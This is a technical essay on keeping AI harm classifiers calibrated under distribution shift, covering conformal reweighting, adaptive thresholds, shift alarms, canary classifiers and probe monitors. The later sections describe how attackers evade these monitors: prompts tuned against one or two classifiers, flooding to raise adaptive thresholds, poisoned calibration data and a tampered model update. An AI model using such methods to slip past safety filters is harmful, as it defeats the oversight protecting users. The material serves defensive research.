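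Records of blocked requests are incomplete in a different way, because a reviewer can judge the text of the request but can't see what would have happened if the model had answered it. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The operator can have the model write the answer without showing it to the user, which reveals whether the answer would have been dangerous but not whether the user would have acted on it. The operator therefore still has to guess how much harm a block prevents, which the cost rule requires as an input.

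### Audits, appeals and referees

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of requests that scored below the threshold, which can detect a large failure but can't measure a low miss rate. If reviewers read 200 of these requests a day and a new attack makes up 1% of passed traffic, they have an 87% chance of finding an example on the first day. At 0.1%, the chance is 18% a day, so they would probably need most of a week. In the running example, only about two in a million requests are harmful and score below 2, so the reviewers would find one roughly every six years.

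The stratified sampling described earlier finds more misses for the same effort, because reviewers can read more of the requests just below the threshold.

Appeals provide evidence about false positives only. Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal. At a threshold of 3, a rise of 0.3 in benign scores would increase the number of justified appeals from about 67 to 173 per million requests. Justified appeals rise in proportion to the false positive rate as long as the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal stays the same. A more prominent appeal button could produce the same increase without any shift in scores. The number of successful appeals is also only a lower limit on the number of false positives, and is usually far below the actual number.

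A second classifier can check all traffic, including requests that the first one passed. The misses it finds, once people have confirmed them, give a minimum for the total number of misses, and a sudden rise suggests a shift. But the second classifier needs a very low false positive rate. At a threshold of 2 in the running example, if it wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests, reviewers would read more than 400 false alarms for each real miss. Like Anthropic's self-assessment method, it can't count the harm that both classifiers miss.

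### Reweighting old examples

When the mix of requests changes but each kind of request keeps its old scores, an operator can reuse the calibration set by giving its examples new weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the conformal guarantee to this case. Each example gets a weight w, the ratio of how common such requests are now to how common they were before. The p-value for a new request with score s becomes

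p = (w + total weight of benign calibration examples at or above s) / (w + total weight of all benign calibration examples),

where w on its own is the new request's weight. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose programming questions made up 10% of benign traffic at calibration and now make up 40%. Programming questions have an average score of 1, and other benign traffic has an average score of 0. At a threshold of 3, the false positive rate rises from 0.35% to 0.99%. We can estimate the new rate without new labels by giving the old programming questions a weight of 4 and the other old examples a weight of 2/3. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight, so 1,000 old examples have an effective sample size of 500.

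Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They aimed for prediction intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more between trials because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

That test used the exact weights, which a filter's operator would have to estimate. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that this failed for three of four safety classifiers. Each request was represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the old-versus-new classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It gave every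 old request the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign, even though the method had failed.

For Llama Guard, compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. Leong measured this for only one kind of shift, which the theorem doesn't cover because the old examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful.

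Weighting can't help with a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set, or when a policy change gives the same text a different label. An operator also can't prove that no correction is needed. If a classifier trained to tell old traffic from new has an average error rate b across the two groups, their distributions differ by at least 1 − 2b in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. But according to *VX-One* (2026), a study of security triage, a classifier's failure to tell the groups apart doesn't prove that their distributions match, because a better classifier might succeed. In each of the study's twelve test weeks, at least 90.5% of prediction sets for benign items contained the correct label, but the share for malicious items fell to 88.4% in one week.

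### Moving the threshold as errors appear

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method adjusts the error level from which the system derives its threshold. A simpler version moves the threshold itself. After each benign request, the threshold changes from t to

t + γ(e − α),

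where α is the target false positive rate, γ is a step size, and e is 1 if the filter flagged the request and 0 otherwise. Adding up these steps over T benign requests gives

average false positive rate − α = (final threshold − initial threshold) / (γT).

If scores have a limited range, the threshold does too, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of requests, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that it holds even if a malicious adversary chooses the data.

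Suppose the target false positive rate is 0.1%, the step size γ is 0.01, and benign scores rise by 0.3, which moves the right threshold from 3.09 to 3.39. Each false positive raises the threshold by about 0.01, and each correctly passed request lowers it by 0.00001. The threshold takes about 15,000 benign requests to get halfway to 3.39. A larger γ would speed this up but make the threshold fluctuate more.

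The guarantee covers only the long-run average. If traffic was steady, a filter that blocked nobody for 999 days and every benign user on the 1,000th would meet a 0.1% target.

The method also assumes that the operator learns after each decision whether the request was harmful. Treating all traffic as benign is a workable approximation for tracking false positives. To track misses, the operator would need to know which of the allowed requests were harmful, and random audits find far too few of these to guide changes to the threshold.

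Researchers have studied versions with less feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system receives the correct label only when it abstains from predicting and queries the label. This is more restrictive than an audit, because a filter's operator can act on a request first and review it later. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the feedback shows whether the prediction set contained the correct label, but includes the label itself only if it did. An operator learns less than this about a request that passed without review.

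### Shift alarms and canary classifiers

Operators can use an alarm to decide when to collect new labels. Leong tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The 800 tests covered four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and both window lengths. The alarm worked correctly in 86.8% of them, and with the 100-score window it went off about 40 prompts after the shift on average. In the remaining tests, it went off before the shift or on a stream with no shift.

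This was an easy test, because almost every prompt after the change was harmful. When new prompts were mixed with ordinary ones, the alarm detected 80% of shifts only once the new prompts made up about 20% of traffic. In simulation, CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. Both shares are far above the running example's base rate of 0.01%. Varied benign traffic, including stories, code and long conversations, raised the alarm's false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on such traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

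Monitoring a classifier's scores doesn't work when an attacker has tuned prompts to fool that classifier, because those prompts score like benign ones. Leong therefore added a "canary", a second classifier that the attacker had not targeted, and raised an alarm when the two classifiers disagreed strongly. An automated attack got 49 of 100 harmful prompts past the first classifier. With Llama Guard as the canary, the alarm caught 37 of the 49. Another canary caught 46, and the two canaries together caught 48. Random text of the same length, added to the same prompts, triggered the Llama Guard alarm for only six of the 49.

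The threshold let about 5% of clean inputs trigger the alarm, which would mean roughly 50,000 alarms per million requests if real traffic looked the same. GPT-4o-mini, used as a canary with a different alarm rule, caught 41 of the 49 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. That false alarm rate is much lower, but at that rate a review team would still have about 7,000 false alarms to check per million benign requests.

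The canary offered less protection against attackers who could tune prompts against both classifiers together. After the attack, both classifiers scored 11 of 20 prompts below the threshold, though some of those had scored low from the start. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had at first judged unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6. Another attack, which explicitly kept the two scores close together, ended with both scores low for 6 of 20 prompts on one pair of classifiers and 7 of 10 on another. All of these attacks used closely related classifiers. A very different canary might do better, but Leong did not test this kind of attack on one. An operator should keep the canary's identity and scores secret but not assume that they will stay secret.

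A canary can also fail without an attack. When Leong limited three older reasoning models to 16 tokens, they ran out before giving a verdict, and the software recorded a default score instead. An operator should count an empty verdict as a monitor failure.

### Estimating whether a verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that reads the classifier's internal state. They trained one small probe on the classifier's "safe" verdicts and another on its "unsafe" ones. Each probe estimates the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy, and the system reverses the verdict when that probability exceeds 50%. The labels came from a language model that applied the policy and mostly agreed with human annotators.

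Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Where they caught 81%, false positives rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, so a lower threshold might have produced part of that gain. But in three of the six combinations, the probes caught missed items and also reduced false positives, which changing the threshold alone can't do. Probes given only the classifier's score caught fewer of the missed items in every comparison.

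To simulate a shift, the researchers added a new category of harm to recorded traffic and raised its share steadily from zero to 30%. They repeated this for ten categories, with ten random seeds each. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its items had arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a shift. A simple comparison of score distributions also detected all 100 shifts, only slightly later and with no false alarms, so the probes' main advantage is that they can correct verdicts.

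After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled up to four batches of 300 items and retrained the probes. In 79 of 100 cases, the retrained system met its earlier standard to within five percentage points on both kinds of error, usually after 600 labels or fewer. However, only 44 of the 79 accepted updates improved the share of harm caught, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. Each measurement of that share had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so some systems may have passed or failed by chance. The labelled audits were still useful because they showed when retraining the probes was not enough and the classifier itself needed more training.

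### Certified thresholds under shift

A threshold with a statistical guarantee on old data may still work reasonably well on new data, particularly if the operator prepares for a shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that choose from a list of options, such as topics for a news story, and answer only when their estimated risk of error is below a threshold. These models are not harm classifiers, but setting their threshold is a similar problem.

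The researchers used Learn then Test to limit errors among answered inputs to 10%, with 90% confidence. They certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two deliberately different datasets, then tried several ways of using them. Nine kinds of shifted data and three random seeds gave 27 tests for each of two models:

| Threshold rule | Violations, 0.6B model | Inputs answered | Violations, 4B model | Inputs answered |
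|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold certified on all the data together | 8 | 39.1% | 3 | 55.9% |
| Threshold from ordinary data | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| Stricter threshold only for unfamiliar inputs | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Stricter of the two thresholds for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

Using the stricter threshold everywhere gave the fewest violations for both models. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be confirmed on new data. No rule eliminated violations while letting the models answer a useful share of inputs. With a 5% target, three of the four rules had few or no violations, but only because the models answered almost no inputs.

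Two or three violations in 27 is still a good result, since the procedure allows a 10% chance of failure even without a shift. But the tests shared data, so the counts are only a rough guide. Confident mistakes remained a problem. In simulated streams that switched to general-knowledge questions, tightening the threshold after an alarm reduced the share of streams over the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

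The operator of a harm filter could copy the stricter rule by calibrating on both ordinary and disguised attacks. If disguised attacks in the running example averaged 3, keeping their miss rate at 1% would mean blocking 25% of benign requests instead of 4.7%. Which of two thresholds is stricter also depends on which error is capped, because a cap on false positives calls for the higher one.

### How an adversary can steer the threshold

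Automatic adjustment lets anyone who sends traffic influence the threshold. Suppose a filter keeps the share of flagged requests at 0.1% by raising its threshold whenever it flags too many. An attacker floods the service with requests that all score about 6, until they make up 0.2% of traffic. The filter then has to raise its threshold to about 6 to flag only half of them, and at that threshold it misses 98% of ordinary harmful requests. The attacker doesn't need any of the flood to get past the filter. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers the average share of flagged requests, which stays at 0.1% throughout.

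Stored calibration data are vulnerable too. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 benign prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on about the ten highest scores, which now all came from the planted prompts. With the threshold reset on these data, the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A slow attack can become part of the baseline. Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row and, after each successful repair, added the latest attack to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. In one sequence, attack material eventually made up more than half of this reference traffic. Two of the five sequences ended with a new campaign that raised no alarm. An adversary could also make the threshold stricter, by staging misses for reviewers to find, until the filter blocked so many honest users that the operator had to switch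 it off.

An operator can limit these risks by capping each account's influence on calibration and requiring a person to approve large changes. If the threshold in the running example can rise by at most 0.1 a week without approval, the miss rate can rise from 18% to at most 21% in the first week. The operator can also keep a fixed reference sample alongside any that the system updates, so that slow changes remain visible.

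A small private set of labelled harmful prompts provides another check. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and used it to hide one category of harm from the filter. For one of the three categories targeted, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the benign-score check or the ROC-curve check. Testing with 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category that the attacker had not seen exposed every successful attempt. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker has yet tried to get round it.
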